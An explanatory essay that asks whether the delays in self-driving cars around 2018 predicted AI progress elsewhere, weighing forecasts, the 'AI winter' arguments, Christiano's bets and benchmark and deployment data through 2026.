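# Whether self-driving difficulty predicts AI progress in other domains

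## Why self-driving cars became the public test of AI around 2018

Work on self-driving cars took off after a 2004 contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Alphabet, Google's parent company, turned the research into a business plan, and the big carmakers followed. IEEE Spectrum, in *The Masterminds Behind Toyota's Self-Driving Cars Say AI Still Has a Way to Go*, called the task "undoubtedly the most ambitious commercial application" of artificial intelligence. By 2016 several companies had named the year in which the cars would arrive. The cars mostly did not arrive, and around 2018 many researchers and journalists treated driving as a bellwether for AI in general. They reasoned that if the method behind the cars was stalling on the road, it would probably stall in other domains too.

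The method was deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers of simple units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes the result to the next layer. The network learns a task from examples rather than from written rules. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* uses the stock example of a cat detector. Engineers feed the network thousands of pictures labeled "cat" or "no cat", and a training procedure gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. The finished network can then sort new pictures if they resemble the training pictures. A network trained on house cats may fail on a lion. Since 2012 deep learning had drawn virtually all the attention in AI, as the psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of it, complained in Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need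 Symbols* (2018).

Self-driving cars in 2018 used deep learning mainly for perception. Tesla described its software as a neural net for processing vision, sonar and radar, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Self-Driving Car Will Go From Los Angeles To NYC In 2017*. Driving decisions still came largely from hand-written rules, often with the help of laser scanners and prebuilt maps, so delays in self-driving cars were only partly evidence about deep learning.

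### Levels of automation and mapped areas

"Self-driving" covered several different products, and much of the confusion of those years came from mixing them up. SAE International, the engineering association whose definitions the industry uses, distinguishes six levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), and *Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, describes them in plain language. At Level 0, the car offers at most warnings and momentary interventions such as emergency braking. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, handles both, but it is still driver assistance because a person must watch the road and take over when needed. At Level 3, the system drives, but someone must be ready to take the wheel on request. Level 4 needs no human driver within a limited service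 area, and Level 5 needs none on any road, in any conditions.

An automation level describes the feature in use at a given moment, not the car, so one car can offer several levels. The main dividing line in the scale is where the human stops being responsible for the driving. *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the rule of thumb: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." A car is in driverless operation when it travels public roads with nobody inside responsible for the driving. Every driverless service that companies were seriously preparing in 2018 was Level 4.

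Engineers build a Level 4 system to drive only under certain conditions, called its operational design domain. ANSI's *Defining Automated Driving Systems in SAE J 3016-2021* mentions geography, traffic, speed and type of road as typical restrictions. In practice, a company picks a district, maps its streets in detail and keeps its cars inside the boundary, a practice called geofencing. This makes the problem much easier, because the car can check its sensor readings against a stored map and the company can choose wide streets and good weather. However, each new city requires fresh mapping and testing, and success in one suburb does not show how the same car would perform in a crowded old town.

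A forecast about self-driving cars could mean a taxi that works in part of one city or a car that works everywhere, and forecasters did not always say which they meant.

### The dated promises

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, gave dates most freely, and he meant Level 5. In 2015 he expected a Tesla to be able to drive itself across the United States by 2018, according to Business Insider (2019). In October 2016 he moved the date up to the end of 2017 for a trip from Los Angeles to New York, and said every car Tesla was now building had Level 5 capability, as Fehrenbacher (2016) reported. Tesla sold customers a "full self-driving" option that a later software update would switch on. The trip did not happen in 2017, as Tesla confirmed with its annual results, and the company promised it again for 2018, according to The Drive. By March 2019 Musk was giving 2020 as the date. A month later he told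 investors that Tesla would have a million cars on the road the following year that needed no human attention. The roboticist Rodney Brooks quoted that forecast on his blog when he argued that the delays in self-driving cars held a lesson for AI in general.

At the end of November 2017, General Motors promised investors fleets of robotaxis in several dense cities in 2019, as The Star's *GM plans large-scale launch of self-driving cars in US cities in 2019* (2017) reported. The cars would carry no human backup driver, according to the Associated Press. Dan Ammann, GM's president, attached the condition that the company "continue on the current rate of change". SupplyChainBrain reported that GM had seen "exponential levels of improvement" over the previous 18 months, a short period from which to extrapolate to the most complex streets in the country.

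Ford had gone first among the American carmakers. In August 2016, it announced that it would produce a Level 4 car without a steering wheel or pedals, in high volume, for ride-hailing services in 2021, in a press release that Electrek reprinted in *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016). Ford also said it would skip Level 3 because its engineers saw the handover from machine to driver as a problem in itself. According to the release, Ford's entire test fleet for that year was about 30 cars.

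Waymo, the Alphabet company that had grown out of Google's project, had the strongest case. In March 2018 it began carrying approved passengers around the suburbs of Phoenix with no test driver at the wheel. On 31 May it announced an order for up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans (Korosec, 2018). It also planned to add up to 20,000 electric Jaguars, enough in theory for a million trips a day. Fox News (2018) reported that the taxi service would open in Phoenix before the end of 2018 with nobody in the driver's seat. But the 62,000 minivans were a maximum. Chrysler had delivered 600 so far, and Waymo gave no date for the rest.

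Companies made many other forecasts. Gizmodo recalled in 2021 that the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft had expected fully autonomous cars to provide most of its rides within five years of 2016, and that a manager at the Chinese company Baidu had promised sales to consumers by 2020. Only one forecast, a modest one, came close. Honda had aimed to release a Level 3 car by 2020 and released one in March 2021.

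### Why driving and not some other use of AI

In October 2019 The Economist wrote that self-driving cars "were also meant to be a flagship for the power of AI", in a leader that the Star Tribune reprinted as *So where are all those driverless cars?* (2019). Other uses of deep learning were further along by then. Speech recognition and image search worked and had millions of users, but they had improved gradually, so no single event marked their arrival. The programs that beat champions at Go did produce such an event, but they had little use outside the game.

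Most adults have learned to drive, in a few dozen hours, and have a sense of which parts are hard. That sense is quite possibly misleading, since what is easy for people may not be easy for machines. People could also see whether a company had succeeded by looking for a human in the driver's seat. In addition, California published company reports on disengagements, the occasions when a test car's automation gave up control or the human took it.

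Musk, GM and Ford had also forecast dates for their self-driving cars, so they could be late, unlike a laboratory that hopes to build general intelligence some day. In the summer of 2018, Popular Science argued that these forecasts might seriously harm the whole field precisely because they were public.

Venture capitalists had put an estimated $100 billion or more into self-driving cars by 2021, according to The Conversation. GM told its investors that one self-driving car might bring in several hundred thousand dollars over its lifetime, compared with the roughly $30,000 it got for an ordinary car. Morgan Stanley valued Waymo at $105 billion in September 2019 after cutting its estimate by 40%, which implies an earlier valuation of about $175 billion.

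These reasons explain why the public was watching self-driving cars, but they don't show whether difficulty in driving predicts difficulty in translation, programming or chemistry. That depends on how closely driving resembles those tasks, and driving may test only a narrow set of abilities.

### How the mood turned

AI had lost funding and interest before, in periods known as "AI winters". The first followed the failure of a single prominent application, machine translation. American agencies began funding research on translating Russian by machine in 1954, but in 1966 a government committee of seven scientists found the machines slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and the funding stopped for over a decade. A second winter lasted from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. Anyone who knew this history had some reason to worry about how a failure of self-driving cars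 might affect support for AI.

Filip Piekniewski, a computer vision researcher, published *AI winter is well on its way* (2018) on his blog on 28 May 2018, and VentureBeat (2018) reprinted it. He argued that deep learning was already in decline, though publicity hid it, and that its problems showed most clearly in driving, where the technology met the real world. He wrote that test cars with Nvidia equipment could not go ten miles between disengagements. He also doubted that anyone still believed in the end-to-end learning Nvidia had promoted, in which a single network turns camera images directly into steering commands. He called the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber test car in Arizona that March the "biggest pin" in the AI bubble.

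His wider claim was that deep learning does not scale. AlexNet, the network that started the boom in 2012, had about 60 million adjustable weights. Later image classifiers used up to a hundred times as much computing, but their accuracy had levelled off, so more computing alone seemed to help little. The argument was serious, but its evidence came only from image classification, and from a benchmark with little room left for improvement. Some of his other evidence was weaker, such as the drop in tweets by Andrew Ng, a prominent enthusiast, from 0.8 a day in 2016 to under 0.3 in 2018.

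Piekniewski reported in *AI winter – update* (2018) that the post drew nearly a quarter of a million views in five months and that outlets including Bloomberg, Forbes and the BBC picked it up. Critics usually objected that he had left out Waymo, whose minivan order came three days after the post. He replied in *AI winter addendum* (2018) that the driverless tests took place on quiet streets with perfect phone reception, and that even a million remotely monitored Waymo cars, run at a loss, would prove nothing about autonomy.

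The addendum also contains a financial argument. Piekniewski wrote that an AI winter comes from the gap between what investors expect and what they get, and that the "focal point" of investment in AI was the autonomous car. Even if driving were technically unlike everything else in AI, a bust in self-driving cars might reduce funding for the rest of the field because the same investors were paying for both. This argument is separate from the claim that the cars had exposed a limit of deep learning, and either could be true without the other.

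The post was hard to test as a forecast because Piekniewski gave no date and called hype a lagging indicator, so a sold-out research conference did not count as evidence against him. His October update was more specific about cars, citing a Reuters report in which a source at GM said "Nothing is on schedule". The update held up less well outside driving. It said that Montezuma's Revenge, a video game that learning programs had long failed at, remained unsolved, and three days later he had to add a note that OpenAI had solved it.

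By then the idea was widely covered in the press. In July The Verge published "Self-driving cars are headed toward an AI roadblock", in which Marcus expected a painful correction. Peters (2018) quoted the article in *Apple wraps itself in AI just in time for another 'AI winter'*. Popular Science reported an estimate by Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. He said that to launch in the early 2020s, the industry would have to cut its safety drivers' interventions by more than 60% every year, and he did not believe it was close to that rate. At 60% a year, a tenfold reduction in interventions takes about two and a half years, while at 20% it takes more than ten.

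Waymo opened its Phoenix service in December 2018, but with safety drivers in the cars and only for some of its existing test customers. SSTI's *The hype cycle of autonomous vehicles* (2019) reported the launch and a remark by John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive, that a car able to drive anywhere in any conditions might never exist. Krafcik was describing Level 5 automation, which Waymo was not building, but his remark was easy to mistake for giving up on self-driving cars altogether. SSTI also cited a calmer view from the technology site Ars Technica, that excessive pessimism often follows excessive optimism about new technologies and that this might be such a case.

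Pessimism about self-driving cars still grew. GM dropped its 2019 launch date. Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, conceded that the industry had "overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles". Chris Urmson, who had once led Google's self-driving car project and hoped that his son would never need a driving licence, now spoke of a gradual arrival over 30 to 50 years. In October 2019 a leader in The Economist, which the Star Tribune carried with these admissions, presented the cars' failings as lessons about the limits of AI in general. Waymo's cars had practised for more than 10 million miles but still fell short of what people learn in weeks, and they handled unfamiliar situations badly. The leader offered this as a "cautionary tale" to anyone counting on AI "for business or pleasure".

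Three months later, the BBC's *Researchers: Are we on the cusp of an 'AI winter'?* reported that several researchers preferred the term "AI autumn". Verena Rieser, a professor of conversational AI in Edinburgh, described "a general feeling of plateau". Edward Grefenstette, who had moved from DeepMind to Facebook, acknowledged that more data and computing had brought impressive advances over the decade, but he did not think this approach would suit every problem.

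## The arguments that took driving as a guide to the rest of AI

By 2020 many writers agreed that the problems with self-driving cars meant problems for the rest of AI, but they relied on at least four different arguments. Some reasoned that a general AI would have to be able to drive, which implied that general AI would arrive late. Others pointed to the deep learning that the cars shared with the rest of the field, which implied that technical progress would halt. Others pointed to how long it takes to get from a system that usually works to one that people can rely on, which implied slow adoption. Piekniewski added that crashes would scare off the investors who were funding the rest of AI, leaving it short of money. Evidence against one of these arguments does not necessarily weaken the others.

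### A general AI would have to drive

In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, Brooks (2019) derived a forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as a system with human-level capabilities, from a forecast for self-driving cars. He argued that an AGI must be able to drive because people can learn to, but a self-driving car does not need general intelligence. Driving is therefore the easier target, and AGI cannot arrive before it. Using Urmson's forecast that self-driving cars would take 30 to 50 years, Brooks put AGI no earlier than about 2049, and he considered even this a very low bound.

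The logic is valid. If an AGI needs every skill that people have, it arrives when the last of those skills arrives:

$$T_{\text{AGI}} = \max(T_{\text{driving}},\ T_{\text{translation}},\ T_{\text{programming}},\ \dots)$$

An AGI must be able to do everything, including drive, so it cannot arrive before machines can drive. But this does not limit when machines learn other skills, or in what order. Suppose they learn to translate in 2020, to program in 2026 and to drive in 2060. AGI would then arrive in 2060 or later, consistent with Brooks's argument, but anyone who used driving as a guide to translation would have been wrong by 40 years.

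One reader asked under the post whether an AGI would be able to drive, since driving looks more like reflex than reasoning. The reply was that a system unable to learn what humans can be taught is not general, and so is not AGI. Defining AGI this way avoids the objection but makes the argument less useful, because the bound no longer covers an AI that could run a laboratory and write its own software but could not steer a car. Most people would still want to know when to expect such an AI.

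The date is less well supported than the logic. Another reader collected interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years and a phase-in over the following decades. Brooks made the fair point that the early deployments would not be Level 5. But the pace of a phase-in depends partly on how fast factories build cars and owners replace them. An AGI would need only the ability to drive, which could exist long before the phase-in ended.

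The bound also doesn't show that someone who expects AGI soon is wrong. If AGI arrived in 2040, it could drive in 2040, so that person should reject Urmson's date. Under the inclusion argument, the two forecasts must be consistent, but that is no reason to trust the one about cars more.

Several readers went further than Brooks and claimed that full self-driving needs something close to AGI. Brooks said he had not argued this and was not sure it was true.

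### The same method in the car and elsewhere

Piekniewski treated driving as the real test of deep learning, so he took failure there as evidence against the method in every domain. His argument did not depend on any definition of AGI. The version of his post that VentureBeat published as *The AI winter is well on its way* (2018) also explains why he thought the method was failing.

A network that learns to map camera images directly to driving actions takes in more than ten thousand numbers per image and outputs very few. Each training example therefore provides little guidance relative to the detail in the image, and the network can easily learn accidental patterns. Piekniewski thought that more computing power would not help much without at least ten times as much data, and that in practice only simulated games could supply that much.

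Piekniewski's diagnosis makes his argument better than one based only on missed dates, because he specifies when deep learning should struggle. It also narrows the argument, because by his own account a domain with plentiful real data, or with more to learn from each example, might escape the problem.

It is harder to tell whether deep learning held the cars back, since it mainly handled their perception. In the Uber crash in Arizona, for example, Piekniewski found it striking that the software spent long seconds trying to decide whether it was seeing a pedestrian, a bicycle or a vehicle, when the sensible response was to avoid hitting whatever it was. This damning failure seems to be at least as much a fault in how Uber's engineers connected recognition to braking as a limit of neural networks.

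Deep learning specialists also disagreed about whether a realistic amount of data could cover every situation a car might meet. A reader of Brooks's post contrasted Wojciech Zaremba, who thought that data from Tesla's half a million cars should be enough, with François Chollet, who thought that no realistic amount would be. Outsiders who took the delay in self-driving cars as proof of a limit in deep learning were assuming an answer to a question that was still open.

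The Economist extended the inference from driving to language. In *An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in* (2020), Cross wrote that self-driving cars "may never arrive at all" without another breakthrough. He blamed a general weakness of machine learning, which recognises patterns well but lacks common sense and gets things badly wrong when the input is unexpected. He added that chatbots and personal assistants had only a shallow appearance of understanding, which would limit their usefulness. He did not expect another full AI winter, because so many companies already used the technology.

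Cross at least used driving properly as a bellwether, to make a refutable claim about a different domain. But the inference works only if language systems run into the same weakness as cars, and do so before they become very useful. Sharing a method does not guarantee that, because two products built with the same method can fail for different reasons.

### Good on average and good enough

In *Humans are very reliable agents*, Vance began the reliability argument by contrasting deep learning's extremely rapid progress in language processing and image generation with self-driving cars, which seemed stuck in testing. Google had started its car project four years before AlexNet, and thirteen years later it had still not deployed the cars on a large scale. Vance's main explanation was that the benchmarks researchers use to compare systems reward average performance, while driving and many other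 applications need more than good average performance.

Brooks had made the same distinction in 2019, when a Tesla enthusiast offered him a ride on the Massachusetts Turnpike at 75 miles an hour to show how far the technology had come. Brooks replied that he already knew, because he had been in the audience in 1987 when the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns announced that his vehicle had driven itself on the autobahn near Munich at 90 kilometres an hour. Brooks attributed the delay in deployment to performance in edge cases, the unusual situations that an average hides. Waymo's first driverless passenger rides came three decades after the 1987 announcement, which is strong evidence that the gap between a demo and a product can be very long.

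This argument is compatible with fast progress in the laboratory, so rising benchmark scores do not refute it. If it is right, systems will look ready well before anyone can leave them unattended. It has probably held up best of the four arguments.

The argument from driving is weaker when extended to every application. A thirty-year gap in driving does not imply one in translation, because the gap depends on how reliable a system must be before it is useful and on what happens when it fails. Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on keeping advanced AI under human control, raised this objection in 2023, arguing that driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance, while a programmer can test code before relying on it. Most domains may therefore have such a gap, but its length could vary enormously.

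### Crashes and investors

In June 2018, Piekniewski made a causal argument about funding, predicting that each death caused by a self-driving car would halve the number of venture capitalists likely to invest in AI. Taken literally, this means that three deaths would leave an eighth of the investors and ten would leave fewer than one in a thousand. He expected every AI startup that quietly folded to have the same effect. He also expected those who had already invested to keep praising the technology while they looked for buyers.

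The damage would spread beyond cars only if investors reacted as if driving resembled the rest of AI, or lost so much on cars that they had nothing left for other projects. The first possibility draws on the shared-method argument. Investors who believed that a crash exposed a flaw in all deep learning might stop funding translation software too, even if they were wrong.

Self-driving companies did go through a winter of sorts. In *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars*, Oreskovic (2022) described a once-booming sector, full of startups and acquisitions, that suddenly seemed to have lost direction. He was writing about one industry, and Vance's contrast between driving and work on language and images suggests that the downturn did not stop work in those other fields.

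Investment in self-driving cars later returned, at least for Waymo, the leader. According to Associated Press' *Waymo’s robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026), the company had recently raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. That is above Morgan Stanley's reduced valuation of 2019 but below the one before the cut. Piekniewski partly predicted this, as he expected Google to keep funding the work for perhaps another ten years. He was much further off in expecting all AI investors to lose confidence together.

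### How far a missed date should move a forecast

None of the four arguments proves that trouble in driving means trouble elsewhere, but they may still provide some evidence for that claim. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely it was if the claim is true compared with how likely it was if the claim is false.

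Take someone in 2018 who gives a 20% chance that deep learning is about to stall across most domains. This starting figure is called the prior. If deep learning stalls, self-driving cars will almost certainly be late, say with a probability of 95%. But cars may well be late anyway, because of rare events, regulation or cost, so suppose that the probability of a delay without a stall is 80%. Then the cars are late. The revised probability of a stall, called the posterior, is

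$$P(\text{stall}\mid\text{delay}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.20}{0.95 \times 0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.80} = \frac{0.19}{0.83} \approx 0.23$$

In a hypothetical set of 100 equally likely futures, deep learning stalls in 20, and self-driving cars are late in 19 of those. Deep learning keeps advancing in the other 80, and the cars are late in 64 of those. The cars are therefore late in 83 futures, 19 of which include a stall. Learning that the cars are late raises the probability of a stall from 20% to about 23%.

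The change is small because a delay is only about 1.2 times as likely with a stall (95%) as without one (80%). Even someone who began at 50% instead of 20% would move only to about 54%. Had the cars arrived on time, the probability of a stall would have fallen from 20% to about 6%, so in this example an on-time arrival would have been much stronger evidence against a stall in deep learning than the delay was for one.

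The calculation uses only the fact that the cars were late, and more specific findings could be stronger evidence. If engineers had shown that adding any amount of data no longer improved their networks, and that finding were three times as likely with a general stall as without one, the probability of a stall would rise from 20% to 43%. Piekniewski was looking for this kind of evidence when he cited image classifiers that no longer gained from extra computing. Counting each missed date separately would overstate the evidence, because Tesla, GM and Ford were attempting similar things with similar technology, so one missed date made the next more likely whatever was happening in the rest of AI.

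### Christiano's bets on ten cities

The 80% figure matters most because well-informed people could learn a lot from the delay only if they had expected the cars on time. Christiano's view is useful here because he bet money on the question.

In early 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He went on to make about a dozen similar bets, because nearly everyone he talked to disagreed with him. He wanted to test the principle that seven years is a long time and that people are too confident when they extrapolate from what a technology cannot do today. He put the probability at 60% in April 2016, 50 to 60% by mid-2017, and below 50% by 2018. He lost because only Phoenix clearly qualified in July 2023, while the companies in San Francisco still had waiting lists.

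Christiano reported that almost everyone he had consulted in 2016 thought 50% was too high, and that the three people who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. Three people are a small sample, and he was recalling their views after the outcome was known. The bets are better evidence, because the people who took the other side at even odds were risking their own money on a delay.

Others were much more hopeful. Vanian (2020), in *Self-driving car companies hit the pandemic speed bump*, recalled that three years earlier a financial analyst had called ten million self-driving cars by 2020 a "conservative prediction". Kapoor, MacDuffie and Wilde (2018), in *Good Judgment “Disruptions from Vehicle Innovations” Challenge*, ran a public forecasting tournament in 2017 and 2018 with nearly 1,600 participants. The crowd started out optimistic on six of the eight questions about autonomous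 vehicles, but later turned pessimistic on five of those six.

The tournament's crowd also made a forecast that was too pessimistic. It gave Waymo only a 15% chance of launching a driverless service open to the public before July 2018, and the organisers ruled that Waymo had done so in March. Brooks would not have agreed, since he was still insisting a year later that every deployment in the world had a safety person on board. The tournament and Christiano's experience both suggest that not everyone was wildly optimistic. The boldest forecasts came from company heads and analysts, while the engineers Christiano spoke to were doubtful.

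A person's earlier forecast for self-driving cars determines how much the delay should have changed their view of deep learning. The table uses the 20% prior and the 95% from the example, and "late" means fewer than ten cities by July 2023.

| Chance given beforehand to ten cities on time | Implied chance of a delay without a stall | Chance of a stall after the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (Christiano in 2016) | 26% | 48% |
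| 40% (upper end of his later view) | 51% | 32% |
| 30% (lower end of his later view) | 64% | 27% |
| 17% (the worked example) | 80% | 23% |

People who trusted the company dates had good reason to be shaken by the delay, which may explain some of the gloomy press coverage. The people Christiano knew in the field thought even 30% was too high, so they belong near the bottom of the table. They had expected roughly the delay that occurred.

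After losing, Christiano concluded that his 2016 forecast should have been 30 to 40% on the same evidence. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field, and he now thought the experts' doubts had reflected real barriers that were hard to put into words. But he also thought a forecast of 10% would have been about as unreasonable as his 60%, because by 2023 the technology and rules were mature enough that the timing of the tenth city depended largely on chance.

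Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) announced on 24 February that the addition of Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando had brought its commercial service to ten metropolitan areas, two years and seven months after Christiano's deadline. At first, only invited riders could use the cars in those four cities. If a city counts only once anyone can hail a car, Waymo reached ten later. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) records that the company opened Nashville to everyone in June. Dallas followed on 4 August and Houston on 20 August. Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) reported that the service reached 14 cities by September, some of them still by invitation. On 14 October Waymo opened San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to everyone. These six openings and the six areas Waymo served before February make twelve, so at least ten were open by then, even if one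 or two of the earlier six still had waiting lists.

Christiano's forecast after he lost was much better. In 2023 he guessed that the public would be able to hail a driverless car in ten of the fifty largest US cities in another two and a half years, at about the start of 2026.

He drew two main lessons for AI in general. The first was that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much larger than benchmark results suggest, which he expected to hold throughout machine learning. The second was to give slightly more weight to sceptical starting assumptions. He kept the change small because his AI forecasts over the same seven years had been too optimistic about as often as too pessimistic.

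He then applied these lessons to what he called transformative AI, meaning systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. He gave it about a 30% chance by July 2033, the same figure he wished he had given self-driving cars. Most of the people he had asked about the cars had thought 30% was too high, whereas this time the AGI researchers he respected most thought it was too low. Anyone who concludes from self-driving cars that insiders know about hidden barriers has to decide how to apply that lesson when the insiders are the optimists.

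## Driving and language, code and science since 2018, compared on the same measures

Christiano lost his bet over the number of cities with a driverless taxi service. That number measures deployment, meaning how widely people use a system in real work. Piekniewski's image classifiers, whose accuracy had levelled off, were evidence about capability, meaning what a system can do in tests. A fair check of driving as a bellwether compares how driving did around 2018 to 2020 with how other domains did afterwards on the same measure.

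The usual mistake is to compare deployment in one field with capability in another. In 2020, hardly any city had a driverless taxi, and almost nobody used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 at work, because OpenAI was still admitting developers by application. Driving looked stuck beside language because GPT-3 could write passable essays, but that is a measure of capability rather than deployment. Vance partly makes this mistake in contrasting cars stuck in testing with rapid progress in language.

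### What the systems could do

Researchers test a car's perception on recordings of real drives in which people have marked the vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. *nuScenes* (Caesar et al., 2020) is one such collection, recorded in Boston and Singapore. One of its measures, average precision, rises as a network finds more of the marked objects and raises fewer false alarms. Caesar and colleagues' baseline network scored 30.5% in 2019. *Center-based 3D Object Detection and Tracking* (Yin, Zhou and Krähenbühl, 2021), first released in 2020, reached 58.0%, and *BEVFusion* (Liu et al., 2022) reached 70.2% by combining camera images with laser data.

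A self-driving car must also predict where other road users will go. *Argoverse* (Chang et al., 2019) set the task of predicting a vehicle's next three seconds of movement from the previous two, with six guesses allowed. The best guess from a simple baseline ended 3.29 metres from the vehicle's true position. *Learning Lane Graph Representations for Motion Forecasting* (Liang et al., 2020) cut this error to 1.36 metres, and *Query-Centric Trajectory Prediction* (Zhou et al., 2023) cut it to 1.07 metres.

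For language, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) collected exam questions from 57 subjects. GPT-3 answered 43.9% correctly, where guessing would give 25%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). For code, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) set 164 short programming tasks and ran each answer to see whether it worked. GPT-3 solved none, Codex, the model introduced in the paper, solved 28.8%, and GPT-4 later solved 67.0%.

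In mathematics, the best model that Hendrycks and colleagues tried on competition problems in 2021 solved 6.9%. Lewkowycz and colleagues raised that to 50.3% in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022). The science row in the table comes from CASP, a contest held every two years in which entrants predict the shapes of proteins before laboratory results are public. DeepMind's AlphaFold made its largest gain there between 2018 and 2020, when deep learning was said to be stalling.

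| Task | Early score | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| Driving: finding objects (average precision) | 30.5% (2019) | 58.0% (2020), 70.2% (2022) |
| Driving: forecasting movement (error after three seconds) | 3.29 m (2019) | 1.36 m (2020), 1.07 m (2023) |
| Language: exam questions | 43.9% (2020) | 86.4% (2023) |
| Code: short programs | 0% (GPT-3), 28.8% (2021) | 67.0% (2023) |
| Mathematics: competition problems | 6.9% (2021) | 50.3% (2022) |
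| Science: hardest protein structures (out of 100) | just under 60 (2018) | 87 (2020) |

These scores have no common scale, so the table can't show how fast language advanced relative to driving. It can only show whether each field kept improving, and they all did. The early driving scores come from simple baselines that other researchers beat within months, which makes the later gains look larger. The winners of the first nuScenes contest had already reached 52.8% in 2019, and measured from that score, the gain by 2020 was about five points rather than 28. Leading language models have since come close to the maximum score on the exam, coding and competition tests in the table. In July 2025, Google DeepMind announced a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils.

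### Whether driving stalled or was only late

California's disengagement reports come closer to measuring the whole task of driving than tests of perception or forecasting do. Waymo reported about 5,600 miles per disengagement in 2017, 11,000 in 2018, 13,000 in 2019 and 30,000 in 2020, so its rate of disengagements fell by about 43% a year. That was well short of the 60% a year that Moore had thought necessary. At 43% a year, a tenfold improvement takes about four years.

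The reports are a rough guide because companies chose their own test roads and had some freedom in deciding which disengagements to report, and because Waymo drove less than half as many Californian miles in 2020 as in 2019. The improvement was also uneven. The disengagement rate fell by only about 16% between 2018 and 2019, so a reader of the 2019 report could reasonably have concluded that progress had levelled off.

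In October 2020, Waymo opened its driverless service in the Phoenix suburbs to the public. Driving capability seems to have improved throughout the period, with one slow year, but the companies had set dates that required much faster progress. As Vance's argument implies, the benchmarks could not have shown how far the cars still had to go.

### How widely people use them

Self-driving cars and the new language models were both narrowly deployed at the end of 2020. Waymo served part of one metropolitan area, and GPT-3 was available to a limited group of developers. Language models became more widely used than self-driving cars after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced 100 million weekly users a year later and 800 million in October 2025. Microsoft, which owns the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, reported 1.3 million paying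 subscribers in January 2024. By July 2025 it reported 20 million users, a looser measure that counts anyone who had ever used Copilot.

Waymo's growth came later. Its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in less than two years, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*.

| Time | Waymo | ChatGPT | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | Phoenix suburbs | not yet released | not yet released |
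| Around May 2024 | 50,000 paid rides a week | 100 million weekly users (November 2023) | 1.3 million subscribers (January 2024) |
| Latest count here | 500,000 paid rides a week (spring 2026), 14 cities (September 2026) | 800 million weekly users (October 2025) | 20 million users to date (July 2025) |

Waymo's rides grew tenfold in under two years, and ChatGPT's users grew eightfold in about the same time, but Waymo started from a tiny base. According to Liberal.gr's figures, Uber carries more than a million passengers an hour, so it matches Waymo's weekly total in less than half an hour.

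Even this table compares work done under different levels of supervision. Nobody in the car supervises a driverless ride, but a person who asks ChatGPT a question usually reads the answer before acting on it. In that respect, ChatGPT is closer to driver assistance than to a robotaxi. A stricter comparison would count only the language and coding work that nobody checks, and would show a smaller gap, but nobody publishes a good count of such work.

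Waymo does not publish a regular national total either. It provided about 357,000 rides a week in California in September 2026, according to Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, which uses the state regulator's data. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, relayed Bloomberg figures that put roughly 2,100 of Waymo's 3,800 or so cars in Los Angeles and the San Francisco area. If the cars elsewhere were equally busy, the whole fleet would provide about 650,000 rides a week. The newest cities are probably quieter, so the true figure may be lower. Herger's guess of 4 million rides a month looks too high, because he attributes almost as many rides to the San Francisco area alone as the regulator counted in all of California.

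### The dispute over how finished driving is

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that self-driving was "nowhere near done". He meant self-driving so widespread that people no longer need a driving licence. He argued that Waymo had few cars because they were unprofitable, and that the company still relied on people working out of sight.

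Waymo's fleet is small. In 2018 the company announced orders for up to 82,000 cars, and eight years later it has about a twentieth as many. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, relayed a report by the news site Semafor that Waymo wants to go from roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 to 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 a year later. The first step requires doubling the fleet in about ten weeks, and the industry's record of missed deadlines is a good reason not to count on those cars yet. Several competitors have also left. Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022, and GM stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in December 2024.

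The service areas are limited too. Bloomberg's figures add up to about 1,600 square miles at the start of September. Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that Waymo began adding nearly 250 more across five markets in late October. The total is still well under a thousandth of the country's area, though many people live in the areas covered.

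Hubbard's data give Karpathy's economic argument some support. Waymo's Californian cars drove 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026, 18% more than in the second, but rides fell by 3%. The cars had no passenger for 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1%. Hubbard suggested that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that cars may have been preparing for new areas, or that a pause in freeway driving, which ended in late July, had left them badly distributed. Demand recovered, and September's rides were 50% above those of a year earlier, though this growth was much slower than the tenfold rise of the previous two years.

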